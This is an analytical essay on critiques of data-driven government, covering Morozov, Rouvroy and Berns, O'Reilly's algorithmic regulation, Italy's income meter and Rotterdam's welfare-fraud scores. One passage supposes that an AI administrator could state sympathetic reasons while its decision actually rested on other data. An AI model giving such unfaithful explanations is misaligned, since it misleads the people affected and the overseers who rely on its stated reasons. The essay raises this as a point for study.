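# Technological solutionism and algorithmic governmentality: two critiques of government by data

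## What the two critiques say and the terms they use

For decades, public offices have used computers to search their records on people for patterns, and have used the results to decide, for example, which tax returns to audit and which benefit claims to check. Two critiques of this way of governing appeared in 2013. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked solutionism, his term for the habit of recasting complex social situations as well-defined problems with computable solutions. Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, and the philosopher Thomas Berns described algorithmic governmentality, their term for steering people's conduct by collecting data, finding correlations and acting in advance on likely behavior. All three wrote before AI systems could hold a conversation, and it is an open question how much of either critique applies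 to an office where such a system drafts the decisions.

### One benefit claim, checked three ways

A benefits office might have to decide whether to investigate a woman who receives a monthly housing benefit. She has changed address twice in two years, she missed an appointment in March, and her water bill is so low that the flat may be empty. In fact, she spent most of the spring looking after her sick mother in another town.

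An official who picks up the file looks at the bills and the rules and, if there is time, phones her. She explains about her mother. The official may believe her, ask for a letter from the hospital, or remember that the rules allow a certain number of weeks away. The official's tiredness or dislike of her accent may wrongly affect the decision, but her explanation can also change it.

The term "risk score" is narrower. It means a number that a model gives a person to rank how likely some event is, in this case fraud. To build the model, analysts collect past claims that the office investigated, say 10,000. Each claim is a row of facts (address changes, missed appointments, water use) and the result the investigator recorded, irregular or not. The analysts pick a formula with an adjustable weight for each fact, and a computer adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs fit the recorded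 results as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the most common formulas, the computer adds up the weights that apply to a person and turns the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). In an invented example, a starting weight of −3 gives a claimant with no suspicious facts a probability of about 5%. Adding 0.9 for the woman's address changes, 0.7 for the missed appointment and 0.4 for the water bill brings the sum to −1 and the probability to about 27%.

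That 27% describes a group. If the model fits well, investigators found something irregular in about 27 of every 100 past claims that looked like hers. No column records her mother, and no letter the woman writes would change the number. People's choices still shape the number and how it is used. Somebody decided whether an honest mistake on a form counts as irregular. The records cover only claimants whom earlier officials chose to investigate, so the model's weights reflect whom those officials suspected. Somebody also has to set a cutoff. If a home visit costs the office €200 and an irregular claim brings back €1,000 on average, visits pay for themselves from 20% upward. So the woman gets a visit, and so does everyone with the same score, though about 73 in 100 of them have nothing irregular in their claims. The calculation does not settle whether visiting them is fair.

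Her label ("possible fraud, 27%") is a simple example of a profile, a set of inferred traits or probabilities that a system attaches to a person.

A language model is also built from statistics on past records, but its records are, more or less, whatever people have written. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of a text, correcting its weights after each attempt, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The resulting model produces text. Given the woman's file, the regulations and her letter, it can draft a decision that mentions the mother, cites the rule on absences and asks for the hospital letter, even though nobody foresaw the mother or made a column for her. An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or drafts official decisions and can read and write ordinary language in this way. However, the reasons in its draft may not be connected to the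 result. An explanation is faithful when the stated reason is the one that actually produced the decision. An AI administrator, like a human official, could write a sympathetic paragraph about the mother when the decision was really based on the water bill.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea Morozov criticizes long predates Silicon Valley. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, as the historian Johnston (2018) recounts in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. Weinberg meant it as praise. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) reasoned that social problems exist because many people individually behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, so solving them means persuading many people. Engineering problems require decisions from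 far fewer people, so he suggested turning social problems into engineering ones. He thought the most important new example was the intrauterine device, which requires a woman to be motivated only once, while the contraceptive pill requires her to stay motivated from day to day. Similarly, safer cars save lives without anyone having to teach drivers to be careful, and desalination plants would let Californians keep their lawns.

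Much of what the critics objected to in 2013 is already stated openly in that speech. The technological fix, Weinberg wrote, "accepts man's intrinsic shortcomings and circumvents them", so nobody has to change their mind. He also saw that a neat solution draws attention to the problem it solves, and he doubted that people would have worried so much about a coming energy shortage if nuclear power had not been there to end it. A solution can also shape how people understand a problem. One of his examples, which he offered as fanciful, was a scheme to give air conditioners and free electricity to every Black family in Watts, the Los Angeles district where riots had broken out in 1965, on the theory that rioting goes with hot, humid weather. Accepting the scheme means accepting that the weather caused the riots.

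Weinberg granted that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He also granted that technology would never replace social engineering, but he thought it could provide more time and more options. A critic who shows only that a fix left the underlying problem unsolved is therefore making a point that Weinberg had already conceded.

Rouvroy and Berns start from Michel Foucault. In lectures at the Collège de France in 1978, the French philosopher used the word governmentality for the ways of thinking and the techniques by which people's conduct is steered, including by themselves. He had in mind an older sense of "government" that covered running a household and guiding a soul as well as ruling a state. A public health campaign, for example, forbids nothing and works when people come to want to be healthy and look after themselves. Techniques like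 this need the person to take part. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic governmentality and prospects of emancipation*, first published in French as *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, give the example of confession, in which the penitent searches his own soul and, by speaking, promises to be what he says he is. Profiling people from their data requires no such self-examination or promise.

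They dedicated the article to Alain Desrosières, who worked at INSEE, the French national statistics office, and wrote about the history of statistics. He argued that official statistics rest on conventions. Before statisticians can count the unemployed, they have to agree on who is unemployed, and the standard international definition leaves out anyone who did even one hour of paid work in the week of the survey. Desrosières (2009), in *How to be Real and Conventional*, asked how statisticians and users deal with objects that exist before anyone measures them but that the conventions also, in a way, create. Because of the convention, people in a public debate can both appeal to the unemployment rate and dispute how the office counts it, and Desrosières wanted them to be able to do both. In a passage that Milewski and Sterdyniak reprint in *An hommage to Alain Desrosières, statistician, sociologist,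 historian and philosopher of statistics*, he hoped to see numbers enter social debate without either rejection in advance or naive respect for "facts that are indisputable because quantified".

Rouvroy and Berns think data mining breaks with all this. They argue that because software finds the correlations without a prior hypothesis, the results no longer rest on a convention that people could dispute. Taken literally, this is wrong about the woman's risk score, because the definition of irregular, the choice of columns and the 20% cutoff are all conventions, just as the one-hour rule is. Early in the article, they do allow that such systems carry human intentions. Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, makes the point better by contrasting profiling with benchmarking. People who rank schools or hospitals must at least try to agree on a measure, which gives them a common language to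 argue in. Profiling doesn't require anyone to have that argument. It still relies on conventions, but the claimant had no part in settling them and will seldom find out what they are.

### The bypass claim and the foreclosure claim

Morozov's critique concerns how people come to see a problem. Writing in Policy Options, he objects to treating all complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions" or as processes that the right algorithm could easily optimize, and he warns that the solution may do more damage than the problem. The reviewer of his book in LSE's *Book Review* (2013) traces the idea to urban planning and to science and technology studies, and adds that a fixation on solutions makes it hard to ask what the problem is, or whether there is one. Morozov calls solutionism an "unabashedly pejorative" term, so calling a project solutionist condemns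 it. The critic still has to show which question the project closed off.

Rouvroy and Berns argue that authorities and companies now approach a person as a profile, such as a potential fraudster or a student with high potential, rather than through what she understands, wants or can say. They call the profile a statistical double when power acts on it in place of the person. Power also tends to act early. In the interview *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy (2020) describes an insurer that cancels a customer's life insurance because of signals of a risk of early death, as though the danger had already arrived. The signals may include what she eats or the nights she spends watching films. This is pre-emption, which means acting on a predicted event before it happens. The prediction is never tested, because an insurer who has dropped the customer has little reason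 to find out whether it was right.

The critiques make two separate claims. The bypass claim is that data-driven rule acts on people without addressing them as beings who give and weigh reasons. The foreclosure claim is that it settles what the problem is before anyone can dispute it. Rouvroy and Berns mostly make the bypass claim and Morozov mostly makes the foreclosure claim. But Rouvroy and Berns also write that algorithmic rule "depoliticizes" the criteria for access to places, goods and services. To depoliticize a matter is to treat it as only technical when people disagree about ends, so this belongs to the foreclosure claim.

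Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose parliament spends a year debating whether the state should hunt for overpaid housing benefit, publishes the columns and the cutoff, hears from tenants' groups, and then votes for the risk score. Nobody has foreclosed the debate. Yet when the score picks out the woman with the sick mother, the office stops her payments without asking her anything, so the bypass claim fully holds. Now suppose the office instead replaces the score with a patient official, or a good AI administrator, who calls every claimant, listens, and changes the decision when the explanation is sound. The woman keeps her benefit, but the call covers only whether she complied with the rules, a question that others chose for her. She may think that the benefit is too low to live on, or that the state should pay people who nurse their parents, but it is nobody's job to hear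 that.

An algorithm's accuracy settles neither claim. Rouvroy writes that whether algorithms make valid predictions is not crucial to her argument, and her logic is sound, since a score could identify every fraudster without error and still leave everyone unheard. But her critics can use the same logic, because a scandal about an inaccurate score is not, by itself, evidence that the score bypassed anyone.

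The bypass claim can be tested on individual cases by checking whether the decision took effect before the person could explain herself, whether her explanation could have changed it, and whether the office gave her the real reason. The claim is weaker the more outcomes change when people supply relevant reasons. With a language model, researchers can test this quite directly by running the same file with and without the hospital letter. An official who sends out form letters also bypasses people, so the claim is a criticism of government by data only if the data-driven office does this more than the office before it. Some bypassing is also harmless. A safer car protects drivers without considering their reasons, and few feel wronged by it. The complaint applies only when a person had something to say that should have counted.

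Testing the foreclosure claim requires the history of the whole system, including whether outsiders could contest the chosen aim before the launch and whether later objections changed the aim or only the settings. If people object that the state should not be hunting poor tenants and the office responds by moving the cutoff from 20% to 25%, that is foreclosure. A public dispute that changes the aim or ends the system is evidence against the claim.

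The strength of that counter-evidence depends on how much the critics meant to claim. Rouvroy and Berns sometimes write as though resistance were hopeless. In these passages, statistical norms seem to make disobedience impossible, and a system takes in each of its misfires as new data, so no misfire can endanger it. If officials scrap even one system after a public failure, that claim is false. Elsewhere they say only that people have fewer and fewer occasions to reflect, object and become subjects, and they expressly deny that the system wholly controls individuals. A few successful protests would not refute this weaker claim, but it is much harder to establish because disputes that never took place leave no record.

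## Tim O'Reilly's plan for algorithmic regulation and Morozov's objection

Morozov aimed the foreclosure claim at Tim O'Reilly's proposal for algorithmic regulation. O'Reilly, founder of the computer-book publisher O'Reilly Media, wanted governments to regulate in the same way that internet companies run their platforms, by setting target outcomes, measuring them constantly and letting algorithms adjust the rules. He seems to have first used the phrase "algorithmic regulation" in a September 2011 post preserved by Tim McCormick, who later questioned him about it. The post concerned a US program that gave states $7.6 billion to help homeowners avoid foreclosure. After eighteen months, about 7,500 homeowners had received money, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. O'Reilly thought the government should have set a target for the number of mortgages relieved, left the banks to meet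 it, and spent its effort on testing the result.

### Regulating the way a spam filter does

O'Reilly explained the idea in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter in the 2013 anthology *Beyond Transparency*. He wrote that a successful system needs a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive, and a periodic, deeper check that the algorithms themselves are correct. Autopilots, credit card fraud checks and spam filters already work this way.

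The spam filter best shows why O'Reilly preferred algorithmic regulation to fixed rules. If a legislature banned emails containing the word "lottery", spammers would soon switch to "l0ttery", while the ban would keep blocking a charity's raffle newsletter for years. A filter starts from the desired outcome, which is that people see the mail they want. A simple filter counts words. If "l0ttery" appears in 50 of every 1,000 messages that users mark as spam and in 1 of every 10,000 that they keep, it is 500 times as common in spam, so the filter gives the next message containing it a higher spam score. When spammers change the spelling again, users mark the new messages as spam and the counts update, so nobody has to amend a rule. O'Reilly describes Google's search results in similar terms. If enough people click on a result and come straight back to try another, the result drops down the page.

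O'Reilly wanted to keep laws, which should specify "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits" and can then stand for a long time. Regulations, the detailed instructions underneath, should change constantly, the way programmers revise code. He complained that existing regulations outlive their reasons and that nobody checks whether they work. A former chief information officer of Honolulu told him about proposing a change and being told it was against the law. When the officer asked to see the law, it turned out to be a policy somebody had set twenty years before. O'Reilly also came across a government job search site for veterans that cost $5 million a year and had a couple of hundred users, or roughly $25,000 per user. He asked a senior official whether anyone routinely calculated such figures, and the official said it would be a good idea.

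O'Reilly also wanted regulators to act faster. After the Ponzi schemes of Bernie Madoff and Allen Stanford, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using software to flag hedge funds that do much better than others with the same stated methods, but it followed each flag with a long investigation and negotiation. Google, by contrast, changes the rules for everyone at once when it finds a new kind of spam. He thought passenger ratings already protected taxi customers better than taxi regulation did, and he imagined speed limits that rise and fall with traffic and weather. He thought central banking was the best existing example in government, because the goals are clear, the figures are public, and the bank adjusts when it misses its goals. People disagree about the timing of rate changes, but most accept that someone should be making them.

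O'Reilly also warned that officials who collect data for one purpose find other uses for it, and that a system that tracks speed also tracks location. He asked for strict limits on reuse, data that outsiders can audit, and the deletion of location data for drivers who obey the speed limit.

### What Morozov objects to

Morozov's book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, which attacks solutionism, came out in the same year. In the extract in Policy Options, he writes that some of the solutions will probably work, but he disputes how the problems are defined. He quotes the design theorist Michael Dobbins, who says that solutionism reaches "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked". Some of the supposed problems may not be problems at all. Inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, for instance, may allow people who disagree to live together.

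His example is online university courses, some of which graded essays by averaging the marks of five random classmates. These courses succeed cheaply if education means passing on facts, but if it means learning to think critically, they have replaced education with a different activity. The president of Williams College, an American liberal arts college, reported that the best predictor of students' intellectual success there was how much face-to-face contact they had with professors. Administrators under pressure to cut costs will tend to buy the cheaper courses, and so adopt the first definition without debating it. Support for slower and more ambitious reform then disappears.

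Morozov applied this objection to O'Reilly in *The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) and *The rise of data and the death of politics* (the Guardian, 2014). He has since raised similar objections to pandemic apps and generative AI.

Morozov first argues that agreement on an outcome hides disputes about how to get there, and that much of politics consists of those disputes. Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy, but some would tax sugar and others would advertise exercise. The outcome itself is also often less settled than it looks. O'Reilly says the point of a speed limit is safe roads rather than slow cars, and he looks forward to automated cars that go faster. On a hypothetical road, a higher limit would save 10,000 drivers two minutes a day each, about 122,000 hours a year, and would cause one extra death every two years. The goal of safe roads doesn't settle whether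 243,000 hours of saved time are worth a life, so a programmer or an official has to decide that before software can set the limit.

McCormick put a version of this to O'Reilly on Twitter in February 2014. He cited the planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 gave the name "wicked problems" to problems where people with conflicting values will never agree on what would count as a solution. O'Reilly answered that being unable to solve every problem is no reason to ignore techniques that work better on some of them. This is a fair reply, but in making it he concedes that his plan covers only part of what governments do, and his chapter has no test for telling which part. McCormick also asked what the goal would be for housing policy in San Francisco, and his record of the exchange contains no answer from O'Reilly.

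In the Guardian essay, Morozov borrows from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben the idea that governments have turned to managing effects because governing causes is difficult and expensive. A phone that buzzes when its owner reaches for a second dessert deals with obesity one meal at a time, and no official has to ask why the cheapest food in her neighborhood is the worst, or why she gets home too late to cook. In a 2019 commentary, the Brazilian institute IHU interprets this as a reversal of politics, which for Morozov has always been concerned with causes. I think governments do tend this way, but not always. O'Reilly's chapter also describes how New York City used data mining to connect illegal apartment conversions with a higher risk of fire, after which building and fire inspectors began to work together. That moved the city closer to a cause, although it didn't address the rents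 that make illegal conversions profitable.

Morozov also thinks responsibility moves from institutions to individuals. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll suggested to him that health apps embody many different ideas about behavior. He replied that he would still lump them together when they replace laws that regulate industries, because they all regulate the citizen. Food companies that print calories on their products can feel excused from cutting the sugar. The burden also falls unevenly. Once enough people share their fitness data with insurers, he wrote in MIT Technology Review, those who refuse will seem to have something to hide, and someone who already works three jobs may end up paying more.

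Schüll then got Morozov to talk about his safe, which had a timed lock. He shut his phone and internet cable in it so that he could write, along with his screwdrivers, since otherwise he could have opened it. He admitted that the safe was a private fix that changed nothing about the companies competing for his attention, and said that it "depoliticizes me by privatizing the solution". His joking defense was that he used the time to write against solutions like the safe, which points to a gap in his argument. One person can evidently use a private fix and still take part in public politics, so Morozov needs evidence that apps reduce the pressure for laws, and he mostly assumes that they do.

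### Invisible barbed wire

His last argument is a version of the bypass claim, built on a lecture that Spiros Simitis, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, gave at the University of Pennsylvania Law School in 1985. Simitis observed that computers already held detailed records on almost every employee, taxpayer, patient and welfare recipient, that such recording was becoming normal, and that institutions could use the records to hold people to standards of behavior. He expected them to use the data to fit each person to a model of the good patient or good taxpayer rather than to improve anyone's "capacity to act and to decide". People would understand less about the decisions that affected them, because nobody would know quite how the algorithms worked.

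In Morozov's update, a phone can warn its owner whenever she is about to do something unhealthy, and she doesn't need to know why it is unhealthy. A recycling bin with a camera awards points, and she only needs to know that points are good to play well. He calls the result "invisible barbed wire", meaning limits on people's lives that they did not choose, cannot rebuild, and fail to see because they feel free to go anywhere. No single company or agency put up these limits. He argues that the harm goes beyond any one decision, because people who never hear reasons get out of practice at giving them and eventually can't argue about how they want to live together.

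Simitis concludes that letting people decide who sees their data will not help privacy much, because they will hand it to the same institutions for a discount. He also concludes that privacy can go too far, since citizens need information about one another and about the state to debate policy and, as Morozov puts it, "occasionally, fire the technocrats".

The word "invisible" weakens the metaphor. If someone says that she understands her fitness tracker and likes it, her denial can be taken as a symptom of the problem the metaphor describes. The argument can be tested only when applied to a particular system, and Morozov names one.

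### The Italian income meter

The *redditometro*, or income meter, officially called "summary income assessment", compares what Italians spend with the income they declare. Pace writes in *The fight against tax evasion, the end of the 'redditometro'* that it first targeted people who declared little but owned villas, boats, horses or even caravans. Parliament rewrote the rule in 2010. The tax agency adds up a person's spending for the year, and if the total is at least a fifth higher than the declared income, the agency may treat the spending as income and tax the difference.

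Suppose the owner of a small bar declares €20,000, and the agency finds €32,000 of spending: €9,000 in rent, €8,000 for a car, €6,000 in school fees and €9,000 for other things. That exceeds the threshold of €24,000 (1.2 × €20,000), so the agency can ask where the €12,000 above her declared income came from. It has to call her in before it sends a bill. She can answer that she used savings from earlier years, or money she owed no tax on. If her father paid the school fees and she took €6,000 out of savings, she has accounted for the full €12,000.

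The rule catches people who hide income and then spend it under their own names. It also flags honest people who live on savings, an inheritance or their parents' money, and who then have to find the paperwork to prove it. It misses people who hide income and don't spend it, who pay in cash, whose company owns their car, or who keep their money abroad. Morozov emphasized this last group in his Guardian essay. He thought such tools useless against the very rich, who use offshore schemes or get exemptions written into the law, and he proposed asking whom a system works for instead of O'Reilly's question of whether it works.

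This supports his argument about means. Almost everyone in Italy would agree that tax evaders should pay, but that does not settle whether the state should start with bar owners or holding companies. The income meter is a poor example of invisible barbed wire, though, because the test is one line of arithmetic, and the bar owner knows why the agency picked her and has a chance to explain. It isn't really algorithmic regulation either, because the threshold does not adjust.

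One part of it did resemble what the critics feared. A 2012 decree let the agency fill gaps in its records with official averages for similar households, so a person's file could include spending that nobody had observed. Those entries were a profile in the full sense, and they counted against the person like spending documented by receipts. Italy's privacy authority objected in November 2013, a month after Morozov's essay appeared, and the agency stopped relying on the averages.

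The political dispute continued for another decade. In 2018 a coalition of the Five Star Movement and the League repealed the decree that listed the spending items, which left the tool without a list to work from for later tax years. Giorgia Meloni's government issued a new decree in May 2024, a few weeks before the European elections. Her coalition partners protested, and within days she suspended it and promised that her government would not introduce a fiscal "Big Brother". In August 2024 the government added a second threshold, so the gap must now also reach about €70,000, which is ten times the annual social allowance for older people with little income.

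The bar owner's gap of €12,000 no longer triggers the rule. With a declared income of €20,000, she could spend almost €90,000 before it applied. The old test of one fifth matters only to people who declare more than about €350,000, since a fifth of that is €70,000.

The tool now brings in very little money. According to Money.it's *Il Redditometro va in soffitta e non fa più paura*, the agency contested more than €35 million in 2025 and collected about 1% of it. Pace puts the amount collected that year at €400,000. Some of the shortfall may be due to delay, because disputed tax bills take a long time to settle, and neither figure includes tax from people who declared more for fear of the tool. The Court of Auditors still wants effective checks on large, unexplained increases in wealth. The tool remains in law, and in July 2026 Informazione Fiscale's *Redditometro* (2026) listed it among those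 the agency can use.

The example Morozov chose in 2013 became evidence against the strong form of his foreclosure claim, because a regulator and several governments reopened the question and changed whom the state pursues as well as how. However, the change did not address his question about offshore money. The new threshold spares the bar owner, but it does nothing to find wealth that never shows up as spending in Italy.

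### Danaher's reconstruction

The legal philosopher John Danaher admired Morozov's MIT Technology Review essay but found its argument hard to pick out. Writing for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he restated it as "the argument from the threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm:

1. Legitimate democratic government needs decision procedures that protect freedom and autonomy, and that individuals can take part in and understand.
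2. Relying on data-mining algorithms undermines freedom and autonomy, and prevents people from taking part in and understanding those procedures.
3. So relying on data-mining algorithms is a threat to democratic government.

To support the first premise, Danaher compares three views of what gives a government the right to rule: good results alone, fair procedures alone, or some of both. The political philosopher David Estlund has pointed out that the results-only view implies that if some people know better than the rest which policies will work, they should rule, and everyone else becomes a recipient of benefits. Most people dislike that conclusion, which is a reason to think that procedures count. Danaher argues that replacing the experts with algorithms doesn't make the conclusion any more attractive.

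Danaher accepts the first premise as reasonably sound, but a defender of algorithms can agree that procedures have value and still say that the better results are worth the loss. Danaher thinks Morozov could win that argument, but he would have to compare the consequences, and his conclusion as it stands only identifies a drawback.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Danaher calls the more controversial. He grants that most people don't understand how algorithms reach decisions, but he is less sure that this has to be so. He also mentions people who track their own sleep or diet and seem to gain control over their lives from it. Morozov predicts in reply that uses imposed by companies and governments will crowd out the uses people choose for themselves.

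I think the second premise holds for some systems but not in general. It fails for the income meter, which anyone can understand and any flagged taxpayer can answer. It holds much better for a case Morozov takes from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, in which software selects people using thousands of variables and an official can say only that this is what the algorithm found from previous cases. Morozov himself writes that how interpretable to make such a system is a policy decision, so the premise describes a choice somebody made. The premise also needs a comparison with earlier forms of regulation. O'Reilly complains about a health reform bill of nearly two thousand pages, and few citizens understood that either.

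### Caricature, alternatives, agreed outcomes and review

Some of Morozov's critics say that he attacks people who don't exist, but he is certainly rude to real people too. Columbia Journalism Review's *evgeny vs the internet* says his primary occupation is irritating influential people in technology, and notes that he called O'Reilly a "meme hustler". Wetmachine's *The "Meme Hustler" hustler*, a blog reply, allows that he can be brilliant when on target but treats his attack on O'Reilly as stupid talk. Alison Powell thought solutionism was the stronger of the two main ideas in his book, but disliked how the book's criticism slid into attacks on individuals.

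In a 2014 New Yorker article, which P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation* quotes, Morozov says that O'Reilly wants to replace politicians' rigid rules with customer feedback, so that a one-star rating replaces a law against taxi drivers leaving sandwich wrappers on the back seat. This is fair on taxis, since O'Reilly wrote that in some ride services "reputation entirely replaces regulation" and saw no ill effect. But it is an unfair summary of his plan, because it leaves out the laws that set goals, rights and limits. The claim in MIT Technology Review that governments want to solve problems "without having to explain or justify themselves" is an even less accurate account of O'Reilly, who asked for public data and open inspection.

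Schüll made the same complaint about Morozov's treatment of the self-trackers in the book, whom she had spent time with and found playful and full of doubt. Morozov conceded that it was perhaps unfair to judge them by their manifestos, and said that he was studying how people talk about technology. That defense works for a history of ideas but not for a claim about what the technology does to people, and he makes both. Still, his arguments about means and responsibility apply just as strongly to the plan O'Reilly actually wrote.

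A second complaint is that Morozov offers little to replace what he attacks. ITIF's *evgeny morozov not impressed*, a review from a Washington technology think tank, finds no convincing argument for why social problems should not be solved. This misreads Morozov, who says in the book that climate change and obesity demand immediate action and that he differs over how to describe them. He also anticipates being called a reactionary. The social theorist Albert Hirschman had sorted conservative objections to reform into claims that it will backfire, achieve nothing or endanger earlier gains, and Morozov admits to using all three.

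Even so, the remedies Morozov offers in MIT Technology Review are thin. He wants people to argue about data as a political matter, to refuse to track themselves if that is what it takes to make policymakers address structural causes, to build provocative services, such as an app that shows how many people would lose their health insurance if insurers knew everything, and to drop fixed ideas about how digital services work. Danaher wondered whether activism could be enough if capitalism and bureaucracy are as powerful as Morozov says. The most concrete proposal, in the Schüll interview, is for laws that regulate industries. But a government that limits sugar will want to know whether people get healthier and will have to measure it, so Morozov needs O'Reilly's second requirement here.

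People do agree on some outcomes, such as wanting less spam or not wanting a website that costs $25,000 per user. In these cases O'Reilly's method is better than a rule nobody checks. Morozov can accept this, since he objected to the recasting of *complex* situations. But it is hard to tell which situations are complex, as O'Reilly's favorite government example shows. The US Federal Reserve has to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, and when the two conflict, a rate increase helps savers but puts some people out of work. Most people accept the Fed, as O'Reilly says. But a committee of people votes on the rate and publishes its reasons, and its chair answers questions in Congress. People may accept the Fed as much for this accountability as for its feedback loop.

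O'Reilly's other defense is periodic review, which he says should measure results against "the original, clearly-specified goal" as well as compliance with the rules. This is a good safeguard against a bad algorithm, but it gives less help to one person with a complaint. Suppose software issues a million speeding tickets a year and gets 999 out of every 1,000 right. A reviewer would consider that a success, but 1,000 drivers would have tickets they didn't deserve. Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, "Code is Law," and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) asks how those people would appeal, particularly if the code is proprietary and they can't look for the bug. O'Reilly doesn't say in his chapter, although a legislature could add an appeal to the rights that he leaves to the law.

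The review also tests a system only against its existing goal. O'Reilly's plan lets legislators change that goal, but the review doesn't prompt them to, because a system that meets its target passes. In Italy, the changes to the income meter came from a privacy regulator and from parties facing an election, and neither was asking whether the tool hit its targets.

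## Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Rouvroy's account of rule by profile

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model made of 500 decision trees to choose many of the welfare recipients it investigated. The people selected had no way to work out why. The Italian income meter, by contrast, is one line of arithmetic, and a taxpayer it flags can respond to it. Rotterdam is therefore a better test of the bypass claim, and of the account of algorithmic governmentality that Rouvroy and Berns built around it. Rotterdam's model is also one of the few such systems that outsiders have been able to examine in detail.

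### The model that Rotterdam handed over

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam live on welfare, a benefit that Dutch cities pay to residents with too little income or savings. The city built its fraud model with the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent two years asking governments across Europe for details of similar systems. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam gave it the code, the list of inputs and eventually the model itself. Officials withheld the training records for privacy reasons and sent charts of them instead, but the city had accidentally left the real records, without names, in the charts' source code. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how they ran the model on these records. The magazine WIRED published the investigation with Lighthouse in March 2023.

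The training data covered roughly 12,700 people the city had already investigated, each labeled fraud or no fraud. About half were labeled fraud, but when investigators checked a random sample of recipients, they found something irregular in only about 21% of cases. The rates differ because the city had picked many of the 12,700 based on anonymous tips or in "theme" investigations of a whole group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. Only 52 of the 12,700 were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative set.

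A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, here up to nine, and gives the same number to everyone who ends up at the same point. One tree might ask whether a person is under 30, then whether she has moved in the past year, and add a little to her score if both answers are yes. The training program builds one tree, checks where its numbers miss the recorded results, and builds another to correct the misses, until it has 500. The sum of a person's numbers from all the trees is rescaled to a risk score between 0 and 1. Each question depends on the answers before it, so the same fact can raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all. The model therefore has no short list of weights like that of the logistic regression described earlier.

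The decision trees used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighborhood, the length of a person's last relationship and the number of days they had had money problems. About twenty inputs concerned language. Others were caseworkers' own assessments, including comments on people's appearance. The city ranked recipients by score and called in those with the highest scores, about 1,000 in an average year. Some had to show bank statements. Others got a home visit, in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefit over small mistakes.

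To see what affected the scores, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both, so that any difference came from gender alone. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth, and people with weak Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as fluent speakers. Age mattered most, and young people scored higher, although the model had been trained on very few of them. When the journalists changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to score in the top tenth.

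They could not check whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often, because the city did not release the fraud labels. But city officials accepted the finding of bias and said their own tests had shown similar results.

### How many of the people on the list had done nothing wrong

According to city documents, the model is 50% better than picking people at random. If 21% of recipients have something irregular in their claims, 1,000 people picked at random would include 210 of them, while 1,000 picked by the model would include 315, along with 685 people who have done nothing wrong. The model would also miss most people with irregular claims, since 21% of 30,000 recipients is 6,300 people, and 5,985 of them would not be among the 1,000.

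The result depends on how common irregularities are, which nobody knows exactly. Earlier random samples had put the figure between 10% and 25%, and one later sample came out at about 30%. With the same model and a list of 1,000 people:

| Recipients with an irregularity | Listed, irregular | Listed, nothing wrong | Nothing wrong in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 850 | 900 |
| 21% | 315 | 685 | 790 |
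| 30% | 450 | 550 | 700 |

"Irregular" doesn't mean fraudulent, either. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's own draft report, the team wanted to predict cases where someone received too much money, and left out intent because the available records could not always prove it. A past case counted as irregular if the city had reclaimed money, or had stopped or adjusted the benefit, so a person who filled in a form wrongly got the same label as someone who hid a salary. If one in four irregular cases were deliberate, which is an invented figure, about 79 of the 1,000 people on the list would be fraudsters.

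The team also ran a controlled trial in 2017. It drew 151 people from the 1,000 highest scores and 101 at random from all recipients, then mixed the two groups so that investigators didn't know who came from which. The investigators stopped a benefit or reclaimed money in 61 of the 151 cases (40%) and 31 of the 101 (31%). This is weak evidence for the model, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time even if the model had no effect. The city stopped benefits in 34 of the high-scoring cases and 9 of the random ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The model did no better than random selection at finding money to reclaim, and the average sum reclaimed was smaller, €2,576 against €3,187. The team reported these results under a heading stating that the model works.

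### Collecting, mining and acting

In *Algorithmic governmentality and prospects of emancipation*, published in the French journal Réseaux, Rouvroy and Berns divide rule by profile into collecting data, mining it for correlations, and acting on people's behavior. They add that the three merge in practice, which makes them harder to question.

Rouvroy and Berns argue that data is collected by default, for no particular purpose. Each item, such as a purchase or a trip, is a trace stripped of its context. People give it up easily because it means nothing alone, and it seems objective because nobody appears to have put any opinion into it. Rotterdam's team gathered 15 gigabytes of records on about 80,000 people. Caseworkers had made these records while paying benefits and helping people look for work, not to predict fraud, so Rouvroy and Berns are right that the use came later than the data.

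The Rotterdam data still carried meaning, contrary to Rouvroy's account. A caseworker's remark about a person's appearance, for example, is already a judgment of that person. One column gave each claimant's language as a number, with codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, and they were more likely than others to get high scores, though city officials admitted that they did not know what 0 stood for. Caseworkers also wrote fewer comments in fields such as "attitude" about people with weak Dutch, perhaps because they could not talk easily with them. When journalists tested the profile of a young migrant worker, the missing comments raised his score slightly.

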